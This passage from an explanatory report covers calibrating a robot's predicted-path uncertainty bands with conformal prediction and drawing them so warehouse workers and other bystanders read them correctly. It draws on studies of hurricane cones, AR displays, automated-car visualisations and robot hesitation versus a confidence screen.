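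This result is encouraging for floor displays, but the guarantee applied only to a single step of a twentieth of a second, and a display needs two or three seconds. The method also used at least 176,000 simulated steps for calibration. A warehouse would have to use a few groups chosen by hand instead, such as quiet and busy junctions or loaded and empty robots. Each group needs its own runs, so a 90 per cent band for five moments needs at least 49 runs per group.

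Engineers should record many more runs than that, because a band's coverage also depends on which runs they happen to record. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the variance of that coverage as about a(1 − a)/(n + 2), where a is the allowed error rate and n is the number of runs. A band labelled 90 per cent and computed from 19 runs may contain the robot anywhere from about 74 to 99 per cent of the time. With 99 runs the range is about 83 to 95 per cent, and with 1,000 runs, the number Angelopoulos and Bates recommend for most purposes, it is 88 to 92 per cent.

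### When people react to the robot

Every figure so far holds only if the next run is like the past ones. Suppose engineers record how far pedestrians stray from their predicted paths while the robot passes close to them, then use those errors to compute a margin that makes the planner give people more room. Pedestrians who used to step aside now keep walking, so the recorded errors no longer reflect how they behave. The errors in the robot's own predicted path change too.

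Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues simulated a car and a pedestrian who moves away as the car approaches, deliberately using a predictor that ignores this reaction. When they calibrated the margin only once, for 90 per cent coverage, its actual coverage fell to nearly zero. Recalibrating after each change of plan wasn't enough at first, because the new margin changed the plan again. They therefore recalibrated and then added to the margin the largest shift in the pedestrian's path that the next change of plan could cause. This kept coverage at the target, but it requires a limit on how strongly people react, which is hard to establish for a real workforce. The simulation also used 1,000 new runs for every update.

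Margins can also be too wide. Binny and Dixit calibrated once and then let simulated vehicles react to one another. With two vehicles, only 0.3 per cent of positions fell outside the margins, against an accepted 15 per cent, and the vehicles sometimes blocked each other completely. With three vehicles that all used such margins, 40.4 per cent fell outside, against an accepted 10 per cent. Because reactions can make margins either too wide or too narrow, an engineer can't allow for them simply by adding a bit to the width. When Binny and Dixit repeated the calibration over four rounds, misses in the three-vehicle case fell to 11 per cent, and to 7.1 per cent when they also retrained the predictor each round.

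Huang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation*, use this repetition in the robot's planning as it drives. The robot first predicts where people will walk and makes a plan as if the predictions were exact. It then simulates a crowd reacting to that plan, measures how far the simulated people stray from the predictions, and computes margins from those errors. It plans again with the new margins and repeats the process until the plan and margins stop changing or it reaches a set number of rounds. The guarantee applies only if the plan and margins stop changing.

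Huang and colleagues tested the method in simulated crowds of ten. They accepted a 5 per cent miss rate at each of five moments, which guarantees at least 75 per cent coverage over the whole 1.25-second prediction. Coverage was 93 per cent with the new method and 85 per cent with margins calibrated beforehand on crowds without a robot. Both exceeded the guaranteed minimum, so the older method did not fail in this test. One round of simulation did as well as three or ten, which Huang and colleagues attribute to using the same movement rules for the crowd the robot simulated and the crowd in the test. Real people follow other rules, and a robot that simulates them badly will compute its margins from the wrong reactions.

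A robot can instead adjust its margins from the errors it observes while driving. *CoCoNav* does this with a rule borrowed from industrial controllers, which responds to both the latest misses and their accumulated total. The limit on misses then applies only over the long run. The margins could miss repeatedly during one shift change and still stay within the limit because they rarely miss during a quiet night, which is little help to people working at the shift change. Huang and colleagues found that an earlier method of this type fell below the guaranteed minimum in a notable number of tests with five people, where it had few recent errors to learn from.

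Drawing the band on the floor may change how people behave. This is an inference, because none of these simulations included a person who could see a band. It fits the research on performative prediction that Binny and Dixit build on, which studies forecasts that influence the outcomes they describe. If workers wait whenever the band is wide, the robot will brake for them less often and the band will be wider than necessary. If a narrow band encourages them to cross in front of the robot, it will brake and leave the band more often. The obvious precaution is to record a second set of runs with the display switched on and calibrate again.

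### A calibrated forecast beside a robot arm

The most detailed evidence on calibration in a shared workspace concerns forecasts of the person's movements rather than the robot's. Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, use cameras to track 13 of a person's joints and predict their positions over the next 0.4 seconds. Conformal prediction puts a sphere around each predicted joint, with a chosen miss rate of 1 in 10,000. The system uses these spheres to control a robot arm and does not show them to anyone. The arm continues only if it can stop without touching any space that the spheres allow the person to occupy.

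The usual alternative is the constant-speed model in the safety standard ISO 13855, under which any part of the body can move at up to 2 metres per second in any direction. Thumm and colleagues compared the methods on recordings of people moving. They placed the failed predictions at random around a simulated robot, in about 265 billion trials, to estimate how often the robot would hit someone when its movement had been judged safe. Their target, a common one for collaborative robots, was less than one such failure per million hours.

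| Method | Median volume (m³) | Joint positions missed, per million | Dangerous failures per million hours, upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant speed | 0.686 | 5 | 0.16 |
| Plain Gaussian | 0.011 | 6,800 | 16,100 |
| Conformal, each joint and moment | 0.090 | 160 | 0.95 |
| Conformal, whole prediction | 0.413 | 1 | 0.02 |

The conformal sets had a median volume 7.6 times smaller than the constant-speed model's, or about half the width in each direction. An arm that has less space to avoid can keep working closer to a person. The plain Gaussian version, which used the model's raw spread and assumed a bell curve, produced even smaller sets. But they missed 68 times as many positions as intended, and the upper limit on its rate of dangerous failures was about one every 62 hours. The conformal version met the target and the Gaussian version didn't, even though both used the same prediction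 model, so the difference came from calibration.

It met the target only narrowly, though, and the conformal sets missed 160 positions per million, above the chosen rate of 100. A plausible reason is that the calibration recordings all came from one person and the test recordings from another, who moved somewhat differently. Thumm and colleagues describe their result as "necessary but not sufficient" for certification, partly because the system has no backup hardware. In trials with a real arm, the robot always stopped before the operator could reach it.

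The error rate also depends heavily on whether it is counted per joint position or per prediction. When the sets were calibrated separately for each joint and moment, a given position was outside its sphere 0.016 per cent of the time, but 1.3 per cent of predictions had at least one joint outside its sphere at some moment. Calibrating for the whole prediction reduced the 1.3 per cent to 0.05 per cent, but made the median volume more than four times larger.

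### A check before the display goes live

Engineers should check the band on fresh runs that they did not use to train the model or set the band's width. They should record these runs where the display will be used, during normal working hours and with the display switched on. For each run, they note whether the robot stayed inside the band at every moment shown. If the band really has 90 per cent coverage, the robot will normally stay inside it in 172 to 188 of 200 runs. A count well below 170 means that the band is too narrow to be labelled 90 per cent.

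The total isn't enough, as an invented result shows:

| Junction | Runs | Robot stayed inside | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 160 | 156 | 97.5% |
| Busy | 40 | 24 | 60% |
| All | 200 | 180 | 90% |

This band meets its claimed coverage overall but not at busy junctions. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend checking coverage in the worst group, and also grouping the runs by band width. If coverage is lowest where the band is narrowest, the display is most misleading when it looks most certain. Small groups need extra runs, since covering only 16 out of 20 could easily be bad luck.

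Engineers should also check the band's width, because a band that fills the whole aisle will pass any coverage test. The width should differ clearly between quiet and busy periods.

Angelopoulos and Bates also suggest testing the computation by shuffling all the recorded errors many times, each time calibrating on one part and checking coverage on the rest. The average coverage should be very close to 90 per cent. This catches programming mistakes but can't reveal that conditions have changed, because shuffling mixes old and new runs. Calibrating on the earlier weeks and checking on the later ones is a better test for such changes.

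If the band fails at the busy junction, the engineers can record more runs there and use them to calibrate a separate band. Until they have enough runs, the display should show only the planned path at busy times, without a band or percentage.

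## Drawing the band so that people read it correctly

People can misread a band even when it is computed correctly. The best-known example is the US National Hurricane Center's "cone of uncertainty", which starts at a storm's present position on a map and widens along its predicted path. The cone shows where the centre of the storm may go, but many viewers think it shows the storm growing. Most experiments on how people read uncertain paths have used storm maps, charts or videos of automated cars, so their results apply to a robot's floor display only by analogy.

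### Which probability to draw

A higher probability needs a wider band. At the warehouse junction, errors two seconds ahead had a standard deviation of 20 centimetres. If they follow a bell curve, the choices look like this:

| Probability | Half-width | Chance that the robot is ahead of the band |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13 cm | 1 in 4 |
| 80% | 26 cm | 1 in 10 |
| 90% | 33 cm | 1 in 20 |
| 95% | 39 cm | 1 in 40 |
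| 99% | 52 cm | 1 in 200 |

The last column matters most to the worker with the cart, who has a problem only if the robot arrives early. In the earlier example, waiting took 6 seconds and a forced stop took 60, so crossing was better when the chance of a stop was below one in ten. An 80 per cent band suits that case, because if its front edge will still be short of the junction when the worker has crossed, the chance that the robot gets there first is at most one in ten. A 99 per cent band would often make the worker wait when crossing was better. If a forced stop took ten minutes, crossing would be better only when the chance of a stop was below one in a hundred, and a 98 per cent band would be suitable.

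Printing the probability beside the band probably won't make up for a badly chosen width. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, a review of research on verbal and numerical forecasts, describes software developers who estimated how long tasks would take and gave equally wide ranges whether they were asked for 50, 75 or 90 per cent confidence. People may well ignore the percentage when they read a range, too. The review also reports that people trusted weather forecasts with a range more than forecasts with a single value, which is some reassurance about showing a range at all.

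People may also think a sharp edge separates safe floor from unsafe floor. With a 90 per cent band, a spot 32 centimetres from the predicted position is inside and a spot 34 centimetres away is outside, but the robot is almost equally likely to reach either. Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr (2017) report in *Effects of ensemble and summary displays on interpretations of geospatial uncertainty data* that the hurricane cone represents a probability of only 66 per cent. A town just outside it is therefore still at risk. They cite earlier work in which charts with boundaries led to more biased decisions than scatter plots of the same data. This evidence is indirect, because it comes from people reading charts rather than standing near a robot. One possible remedy is to draw a 50 per cent band inside the wider one, so that people see the risk fall in steps.

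The edge of the band should at least allow for the size of the robot. The hurricane cone shows only where the storm's centre may go, and the winds reach well beyond it. Similarly, robot software often predicts the position of a single point, such as the middle of the chassis. If the robot is 80 centimetres long, its front is 40 centimetres ahead of its middle, so a band that allows for 33 centimetres of error in the predicted position has to mark the floor up to 73 centimetres ahead of the predicted centre.

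Drawing a confidence interval instead of a prediction interval is a worse mistake, because in the warehouse log the confidence interval's half-width was 2 centimetres and the prediction interval's was 39. In *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects*, Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman (2020) showed people a treatment's results with either a 95 per cent confidence interval or a 95 per cent prediction interval. People who saw confidence intervals overestimated the treatment's effect and were willing to pay more for it. In a second experiment, rescaling the chart's axis reduced the error, but prediction intervals reduced it more. A worker can't tell which kind of interval a strip on the floor shows, so the engineers have to draw the right one.

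### How far ahead to draw

The display has to show the predicted path far enough ahead to cover the time the person needs to look and act. If the worker needs half a second to look and two seconds to push the cart across the robot's lane, the display has to cover at least 2.5 seconds. Extending the band further into the future doesn't help once it is so wide that the worker would wait regardless.

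Better forecasts move that limit only slowly. *Predicting Tropical Cyclone Track Forecast Errors using a Probabilistic Neural Network* (2025) lists the radius of the Atlantic hurricane cone for each year. In 2023 the radius was 26 nautical miles at 12 hours and 205 at five days, about eight times as much. In 2013 it was 33 and 229 at the same two times.

A path drawn a fixed number of seconds ahead gets longer as the robot drives faster. Colley, Speidel and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Uncertain Trajectory Prediction Visualization in Highly Automated Vehicles*, made the paths in their simulated car ride longer at higher speeds for this reason. Two of their participants still found the paths too short.

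A display can show the rest of the route without a band. The headset in *Evaluating the Impact of Adaptive Extended Reality on Human-Robot Interaction* drew the robot's overall route in green and its constantly recalculated local route in blue, so people could see the long-range plan and the short-range corrections together. It showed the arm's final position as a see-through copy, which it removed after a delay to avoid clutter.

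A band widens more obviously the further ahead it extends, and the best-documented misreading is to take this widening as a sign that the thing being predicted is growing. Padilla and colleagues showed about 180 students hurricane forecasts, either as a cone or as a set of possible tracks. Some students were given a circle representing the storm's current size and chose one of nine circles to show its size when it reached an oil rig. The forecast contained no information about size, so the correct answer was the same circle. At the centre of the forecast, students who saw the cone raised their answer by 0.69 of a step more than students who saw the tracks, with each step being a circle 30 per cent larger. Other students judged wind speed, with a similar result.

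Afterwards, 70 per cent of those who had seen the cone agreed that it showed the hurricane getting larger, compared with 39 per cent of those who had seen tracks. The widening means that forecasters are becoming less certain about the path. Only 39 per cent of the cone group agreed that the display showed this, compared with 53 per cent of the tracks group. The students were in Utah, and few had experienced a hurricane.

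Workers might think the wide end of the band shows a wide turn, or the place where the robot is most dangerous. Drawing the robot's outline inside the band at one, two and three seconds, always at the same size, could prevent both mistakes, though no experiment described here has tried it.

### One path or several

When the robot will either cross the junction or stop short of it, a single band that covers both outcomes also covers the floor between them. Drawing only the more likely outcome avoids this but hides the other one.

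Colley and colleagues faced this choice in their second study, which used a real prediction program. The program computed six possible paths for each nearby vehicle over the next three seconds and gave each path a probability. The video showed only the most likely one, to avoid clutter. On a benchmark of recorded traffic, the program had a miss rate of 63 per cent, so the single path on the screen may often have been wrong. Viewers easily forget that the path they see may be wrong. The textbook chapter *Visualizing uncertainty* points out that people told that a party will probably win an election tend to take this to mean that it will win.

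Drawing many sampled paths shows separate clusters and unusual outcomes that an average would hide. In *How Data Journalists Visualize Uncertainty* (2026), a journalist describes running 1,000 simulations of a storm's path and displaying them all. Others discussed colouring each region by its probability of hurricane-force winds. A robot's display could similarly colour each patch of floor by the chance that the robot will occupy it in the next three seconds. Bystanders mainly want to know whether the robot will reach them, and this display would show how likely that is, but not when it would happen within those three seconds.

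People also misread sampled paths, because they give too much weight to individual lines. In a second experiment by Padilla and colleagues, 43 students saw a set of hurricane tracks and two oil rigs, and chose the rig that would suffer more damage. The right answer was always the rig nearer the centre of the forecast. Students chose it 99.7 per cent of the time when a track happened to run through it, but only 64 per cent of the time when a track ran through the other rig. A third experiment also allowed the answer "equal damage". Of the answers that named a rig, 55 per cent were correct when a track ran through the other rig.

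A worker could make the same mistake by standing between two lines on the floor, because the robot is wider than a line. A display should therefore draw each path at the robot's full width. Twenty paths drawn this way overlap to form something like a band again, darkest where the robot is most likely to go. This may be a good compromise, since it has no single sharp edge and still shows a separate cluster of paths where the robot stops.

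A hypothetical outcome plot avoids the problem of fixed lines by animating one possible outcome after another. In Hofman and colleagues' second experiment, it also reduced error more than rescaling the axis did. But the viewer needs time to watch. If each path appears for 0.4 seconds, a worker who looks for two seconds sees five. If the chance of a stop is one in five, there is about a one-in-three chance that all five paths show the robot crossing. If the chance of a stop is one in ten, that rises to nearly six in ten. An operator who watches for half a minute sees 75 paths and can form a fair impression of how likely a stop is.

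Countable dots need less watching. Twenty dots, each standing for a one-in-twenty chance, can mark where the robot may be in two seconds. At the junction, they would lie between 2.6 and 3.4 metres ahead, with most of them near 3 metres. If two dots lie beyond the edge of the junction, the chance that the robot will have entered it by then is about one in ten. *Uncertain Pointer* (Tsai, Tacconi and colleagues, 2026) leaves such dot plots out of its survey of AR graphics because designers cannot use them directly to mark objects. Dots are easier to use on a floor, where distances are already to scale. Counting them still takes a second or two, so they probably suit a co-worker inspecting a plan better than someone pushing a cart. There seems to be no trial of them with robots.

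A band can also make people surer than a bare line does. In *A Bayesian cognition approach for belief updating of correlation judgement* (2020), people judged how strongly two quantities were related, using charts with a line, a cone around the line, or animated outcomes. The cone reduced people's uncertainty more than the line alone, while the animation made no significant difference. When the chart rested on only ten data points, both the cone and the animation made people less sure, as they should. A narrow band around a robot's path could likewise raise people's self-reported confidence, which is harmful if the band is wrong. Padilla, Kay and Hullman (2020), in *Uncertainty Visualization*, conclude that no single way of showing uncertainty is guaranteed to improve decisions in every field.

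### Colour, transparency and blur

*Augmented Reality Displays for Communicating Uncertainty Information in Automated Driving* (Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, 2018) compared 11 visual properties that can show levels of uncertainty. At Loughborough University, 46 people looked at pictures of a road overlaid with graphics about either the car's steering or its braking and acceleration. For each visual property, they sorted three versions by urgency. The researchers chose the word "urgency" because people in pilot studies had struggled with the idea of a system's uncertainty.

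A score of 1 means that everyone sorted the versions in the same order, and 0.5 means that people did not agree on a direction. These are six of the 11 properties:

| Visual property | Steering | Braking and acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Hue (blue, purple, red) | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Saturation | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Transparency | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Size | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| Sharpness of the edge | 0.77 | 0.59 |
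| Position | 0.57 | 0.83 |

People also rated hue the most suitable, at about 80 out of 100, compared with 68 for transparency in the steering group and 59 in the braking group.

Blur did badly. In earlier research on maps, a fuzzy edge suggested uncertain data, but Kunze and colleagues found that a sharper edge seemed more urgent. A designer who blurs a band to warn that the robot may leave it could therefore make the band look less important.

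The sorting task shows that people agree on the order of blue, purple and red, but not that they understand red as "the prediction is unsure". If a colour gradient along the path runs from blue for certain to red for uncertain, the floor right in front of the robot is blue and the far end is red. A bystander who reads red as urgent will look at the far end instead of the floor near the robot. Changing the colour of the whole band when the plan becomes less reliable avoids this conflict. The participants also compared the versions side by side on a monitor, which is easier than recognising one alone on a warehouse floor.

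Colley and colleagues tested this kind of gradient in their first study, the most relevant trial so far of different ways to draw path uncertainty. They recruited 280 people in the United States, who each watched one two-minute video of a simulated automated car driving through a city. The video showed paths for the car and other vehicles as a single line, a pair of lines marking the vehicle's edges, or a widening cone. Each shape came with or without a gradient from blue to red, and with or without fading towards the far end. This made 12 designs, each shown to a different group, and a thirteenth group saw no paths.

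None of the designs differed significantly from the video without paths in trust, perceived safety or mental workload. Fading lowered people's understanding of the car, except with the coloured pair of lines. On a separate scale for understanding the situation, the single line scored 14.4, while the pair of lines and the cone both scored about 12.9. The difference between the single line and the cone could be due to chance (p = 0.08), but there is no sign that the cone helped. Each group had only 19 to 24 people, so the study could have missed small effects.

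Colley and colleagues report in their abstract that colour conveys uncertainty best, but the evidence for this is weak. Colour's effects depended on whether the path also faded, and the researchers acknowledge that no design was clearly best. They chose a coloured line for their second study partly because earlier work, including the Loughborough study, had favoured hue.

The simulated car followed a scripted route, and every coloured path ran from blue to red. The colours could show viewers that the near future is more certain than the far future, but not that one junction was riskier than another. A band whose width or colour varies with the situation gives viewers more information than any of these 12 designs did, and might have more effect.

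### What drawn paths did to trust

For the second study, Colley and colleagues filmed a real drive with a person at the wheel, then added paths computed afterwards by the prediction program and planning software. They showed the almost seven-minute video to another 238 people and asked them to imagine they were in an automated car. One group saw no paths, one saw the car's own planned path, one saw predictions for other vehicles, and one saw both. All the paths had the blue-to-red colouring.

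| What the video showed | Rating | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car's own planned path | Trust (1–5) | 3.41 | 3.71 |
| Car's own planned path | Clear what the car will do (1–7) | 4.90 | 5.10 |
| Predictions for other vehicles | Control of speed and braking (1–7) | 5.24 | 5.67 |
| Predictions for other vehicles | Control of steering (1–7) | 5.51 | 5.93 |

The rise in trust was statistically significant in the analysis that separated the two kinds of path (p = 0.004), but not in a simple comparison of the four groups (p = 0.09). No group saw an uncoloured path, so the rise may have come from seeing the plan drawn at all rather than from the uncertainty colouring.

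The ratings of the car's control are more troubling. Everyone saw the same drive, but people thought the car steered and braked better when the video included predictions for other vehicles. They did not rate its ability to recognise or predict those vehicles significantly higher, even though that was what the predictions showed. A good-looking picture seems to have improved their opinion of the driving.

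A similar trial suggests that an unpopular picture has the opposite effect. Colley, Rädler and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning Visualizations*, showed 216 people a city drive with various graphics, including paths made of arrows that ranged from blue (certain) to pink (uncertain). People liked the prediction graphics least, and when they disliked the graphics, they also thought less of the car's abilities. The researchers still saw signs of overtrust overall.

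The abstract of the 2023 paper reports that showing predictions for other vehicles improved perceived safety, but the results section reports no significant difference in perceived safety between the groups. The result closest to an effect (p = 0.05) concerns the car's own planned path, not the predictions. Designers should not rely on the abstract's claim.

One participant wrote that the colours raised doubts about whether the car could handle the driving. If the software was unsure at that moment, a good display should cause such doubt. The study can't show whether the doubt was appropriate, because the car was equally reliable in all four groups. As Colley and colleagues point out, a test of calibrated trust needs both a more reliable and a less reliable car. They also measured only what people reported, so the study contains no evidence that anyone would have made a better decision.

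### Clutter beside real robots

No trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to have drawn path uncertainty for people near a real robot. Several have shown plain paths or previews, and the main warning from them is that graphics hide things people need to see. This applies more strongly to a band, which covers more of the view than a line.

In *ARTOO-DARTU*, Fronk, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured this drawback with 34 people and a small wheeled robot. Participants wore AR headsets and sent the robot to catch virtual monsters. Some monsters were "inside" real boxes, which participants had to find by a label or an object on top. In some rounds, the headset showed no graphics about the robot. In others, it showed the robot's planned path, a sphere around the robot, and messages about its state. For half the participants, any graphic that covered a label or object became transparent.

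With this fading, the graphics cut the average time per target from 38.2 to 31.8 seconds. Without it, the same graphics raised the time from 35.5 to 44.9 seconds. Trust in the robot did not change significantly in either group. The trial can't separate the path's effect from that of the other graphics, and the sphere and messages probably hid more than the path did.

People's preferences were a poor guide to whether the graphics slowed them down. Overall, 83 per cent ranked a round with graphics as their favourite. Even if all the others were in the group without fading, most of that group must still have preferred graphics, which had slowed them down in at least one version of the task.

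Graphics showing a robot arm's path hang in mid-air, often between the viewer and the work. *Exploring Augmented Reality Visualizations for Communicating Robot Intent in Robotic Ultrasound* (Schreiter, Tan and colleagues) tested four designs with six people, who watched an arm carry a mock ultrasound probe towards a table. The arm's path appeared as a continuous ribbon or as a row of spheres, boxes or arrowheads. People preferred the arrowheads because they showed the direction of movement. The ribbon, which most resembles a band, hid the scene and scored lowest for helping people predict the arm's next movement, at 2.5 out of 5 compared with 3.0 to 3.3 for the others. Six people are too few to establish a ranking, and none of the designs showed uncertainty.

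The pilot study in *ReachVox* (Hauck, Abdlkarim and colleagues, 2025), also with six people, suggests the same. It showed a robot arm in many see-through positions along its path, which helped people judge how much space the arm would take up but hid the engine they were working on. The main study instead used small green and red dots on the engine to mark where the arm could reach. Twenty people positioned the engine in 50 seconds on average with the dots, compared with 62 without them. The pilot and main study both took place in virtual reality.

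But large shapes sometimes work well. Schreiter and colleagues describe an earlier trial in which Gruenefeld and colleagues compared a path, a preview of the arm and a simple cylinder around the arm's working space. With the cylinder, people felt safest and were best at anticipating the arm's next movement. It probably worked because the task was to stay clear of the arm. Someone who has to see fine detail inside that space needs a sparser display.

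Making the graphics smaller or fainter can also make the uncertainty harder to judge. In an online study with 40 people, Tsai and colleagues marked objects with several levels of uncertainty, in scenes where the objects were near or far and sparse or crowded. People distinguished the levels best when the marks differed in size or carried a percentage, but these marks also hid more of the objects. Marks that differed in opacity or colour hid less but were harder to judge. The Loughborough participants had preferred transparency to size, and Tsai and colleagues attribute the different results to the road graphics being larger than theirs. A broad strip on a warehouse floor is closer to the road graphics, so colour is a sensible choice there. Small marks around a robot arm may need to vary in size instead. Bright light makes colour and opacity harder to see through AR glasses.

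### A first drawing for the junction

For the worker with the cart, a reasonable starting point is a plain strip on the floor that covers the next three seconds of the robot's predicted path. The strip is wide enough at each moment for the robot's body plus an 80 per cent interval for its position. Outlines of the robot at one, two and three seconds show the timing. If the software estimates more than a one-in-ten chance that the robot will stop short, a bar across the strip marks where it may stop. The whole strip turns from blue to red when the plan is likely to change, and nothing fades or blurs. Small arrowheads show the rest of the route.

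This design is an educated guess, so the engineers should check how people read it before they switch it on for a whole shift. They could easily adapt Padilla and colleagues' questions about the hurricane cone. A dozen workers could look at the strip for two seconds and then answer whether the robot will take up more room at the far end, whether it can leave the strip, and which part of the floor it will reach first. If several get the same question wrong, changing the drawing is better than adding a training session, because visitors and temporary staff will see the strip without any training.

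## Choosing between a screen, a number and the robot's own movement

Drawing a band on the floor or in a headset takes equipment that many robots lack. A simpler alternative is to reduce the uncertainty to a single confidence level, which a small screen can show as a percentage or a picture. A robot without a screen can show it by pausing and slowing down when it is less sure, as a hesitant person would. Two trials have compared screens with movement, one beside a robot arm and one in front of a simulated car. Neither used uncertainty computed from a real path, so their results are only indirect evidence about showing path uncertainty.

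### What a single confidence leaves out

Suppose the robot approaching the warehouse junction displays "80 per cent" instead of a band. (The figures in this example are invented.) The other 20 per cent might be the chance that the robot will stop short of the junction, in which case the worker with the cart loses a few seconds by waiting. Or it might be the chance that the robot will turn into the worker's aisle, in which case the worker should back away. The number is the same in both cases because it leaves out where the robot may deviate from its plan. It also leaves out when the robot may deviate, although a change of course in half a second is more urgent than one in three seconds.

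A calibrated band has the same probability at quiet and busy junctions, and only its width changes, so that probability can't serve as the stated confidence. To get a number that varies, engineers have to choose an event, such as the robot being within 30 centimetres of its predicted position two seconds from now, and compute its probability. If the errors follow a bell curve, that probability is 87 per cent when the standard deviation is 20 centimetres and 55 per cent when it is 40.

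A more useful number for the worker would be the probability that the robot enters the junction within the next two and a half seconds. It could be quicker to use than a band, because the worker wouldn't have to compare the band's edge with the cart's route. But someone with a slower cart or standing further down the aisle would need a different number, whereas several people can use the same band for different decisions.

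### Hesitation as a signal

Robot hesitation began as a way to settle conflicts over space. *Dance2Hesitate* (2026), which presents a collection of hesitant robot movements taught by dancers, traces it to recordings of people reaching for the same object at once. Researchers based a robot arm's movement profile on how those people's hands slowed. Hough and Schlangen later conveyed a simple robot's level of uncertainty by varying how it carried out its task, and observers could infer that level.

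A worker who sees the robot pause at the junction may take it as an invitation to cross, because people pause to let each other go first. But if the robot paused only because its software couldn't predict what would happen next, it may start again at any moment.

People can recognise hesitation in a robot arm fairly well when they are looking for it. In *Anatomy of Uncertainty*, Bector, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) showed 55 people animations of an arm approaching an object in four ways. In the hesitant version, the arm paused five times and backed away by 5 centimetres three times. Given six possible answers, 34 people chose "hesitant" and 14 chose "fearful". Before they saw those options, their most common word for this version was "confused". More people, 47, identified the confident version, which had one pause and no retreats.

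Designers can make the hesitation look stronger or weaker. When Bector and colleagues compared an arm that backed away five times with one that backed away once, 54 of the 55 participants found the first more hesitant. Longer pauses had a similar effect. However, longer pauses and more retreats also made the fearful version look more fearful, so exaggerating them may not help people tell hesitation from fear. The participants also knew they were supposed to judge the arm's state and had no work of their own to do.

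Hesitation has drawbacks too. In *Expressive Robot Motion Timing* (2018), pauses made a robot arm seem less confident, but also less competent and less natural. Pauses also take time, and the five in Bector and colleagues' hesitant movement total more than eight seconds, which is longer than the worker at the junction would lose by waiting for the robot to pass.

### Packing pills beside a robot arm

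In *Robot-Assisted Decision-Making*, Schömbs, Pareek and colleagues (2024) compared a robot's hesitation with a screen as ways to convey its confidence. In a laboratory at the University of Melbourne, they told 36 people that a factory mishap might have made some pills defective. For each package, a robot arm picked up a box of possibly affected pills, conveyed how confident it was that they were not defective, and packed the box. The participant added a box known to be safe, closed the package and sent it either to shipment or to additional testing.

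Half the participants saw the confidence on a phone mounted at the end of the arm. The phone showed no numbers, only 100 small pill boxes, with one white box for each percentage point of confidence and the rest in dark grey.

For the other half, the arm hesitated more when the confidence was lower. It hovered above the box for 6 × (1 − c) seconds and then took 5 + 5 × (1 − c) seconds to carry it to the package, where c is the confidence as a fraction. At 100 per cent confidence, the arm didn't wait and the journey took 5 seconds, while at 16 per cent it waited for 5 seconds and the journey took 9.2.

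Everyone packed three batches of ten, in varying order. In one batch, the confidence was always 100 per cent. In another, it was mostly between 90 and 99 per cent, but the researchers included two low values. In the remaining batch, it was mostly between 15 and 25 per cent, but they included two high values.

| | Hesitation | Screen |
|---|---|---|
| Packages shipped per batch of ten, on average | 7.0 | 4.7 |
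| People who shipped all ten at 100% confidence | 12 of 18 | 7 of 18 |
| People who changed their mind during that batch | 0 of 18 | 6 of 18 |

People clearly used the confidence information. Across both groups, they shipped an average of 8.4 packages when confidence was 100 per cent, 7.2 in the high batch and 1.9 in the low batch. The average number shipped differed significantly between hesitation and the screen (p = 0.002). The difference between 12 and 7 people could be chance if taken alone (p = 0.18 in an exact test on those counts).

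Overall trust in the robot did not differ significantly between hesitation and the screen, or between the levels of confidence. With 18 people in each group, the trial could have missed a moderate difference. But it shows that people can act quite differently on two displays while reporting similar trust.

A test that Schömbs and colleagues ran beforehand helps explain why the hesitation group shipped more. Sixty people, about ten for each of six designs, watched video clips online and classified the robot's confidence as low, high or 100 per cent. Those who saw the hesitation later used in the laboratory recognised low confidence 97 per cent of the time, but they classified high and 100 per cent confidence correctly only about half the time, as if guessing between the two. Those who saw the pill-box icons were right 77 to 83 per cent of the time at every level. People therefore seem to learn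 from hesitation only whether the robot is sure or unsure, and to see an arm at 92 per cent as sure.

### What counted as a correct decision

Schömbs and colleagues defined shipping as correct only when the confidence was 100 per cent, and testing as correct at any lower value. They emphasise that more people in the hesitation group decided correctly in the 100 per cent batch. Over the whole task, however, the reported averages imply that the screen group made fewer mistakes. Participants should have shipped only 10 of the 30 packages. The hesitation group shipped about 21 on average, so at least 11 of its decisions were wrong, while the screen group shipped about 14.

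The rule is a convention, because there were no real defects to detect. The researchers drew the confidence values at random from each range, and participants had no way to check whether the arm was right. Sending a package for testing also carried no penalty.

If the costs were real and the confidence values accurate, the right decision would be to ship whenever confidence was above a certain threshold. For example, if a test costs one unit and shipping defective pills costs 20, shipping is better above 95 per cent. Most people with the screen said they used a personal threshold, typically between 90 and 95 per cent. This would have been hard to do by watching the arm, because its waiting time and travel time each differed by about a tenth of a second between 94 and 96 per cent confidence.

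Some participants let the robot decide. One assumed that the arm wouldn't pack a box if it was completely unsure, but it packed every box. This is a weakness of showing uncertainty through movement in the middle of a task. When the robot hesitates and then carries on, people may think it is no longer uncertain.

### Why people distrusted a robot that was always certain

Several people with the screen became suspicious during the 100 per cent batch, when all the icons lit up for box after box. Some concluded that the robot was overconfident or that something had gone wrong with it. One participant wanted the results to vary as evidence that the robot was really working. Others found 100 per cent plausible.

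Only a few people in the hesitation group had such doubts. Schömbs and colleagues suggest that an arm that never paused looked like a robot moving normally, so people had no reason to question it. The screen was also more noticeable and may have made people think harder about each box. The researchers add that the repetition may have surprised people, and that the trial can't separate the effect of the repetition from the effect of the value.

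The researchers treat this distrust as a cause of wrong decisions, and suggest conveying repeated 100 per cent confidence through movement instead. That would probably lead people to accept more of the robot's judgements. But the participants had reason to doubt the scores, because they didn't know how well the arm could detect defects, and a broken sensor could also have produced ten perfect scores in a row. Replacing the scores with smooth movement would remove the doubt without giving people a better reason to trust the robot.

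It is more honest to show 100 per cent only if the evidence supports it, which it rarely will. For comparison, in conformal prediction, 99 past cases cannot support a guarantee above 99 per cent. The screen could also show the robot's record, such as "wrong in 3 of the last 1,000 boxes". Some participants asked for something similar, because they wanted to know what the arm was checking and how it arrived at its confidence.

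### Crossing in front of an automated car

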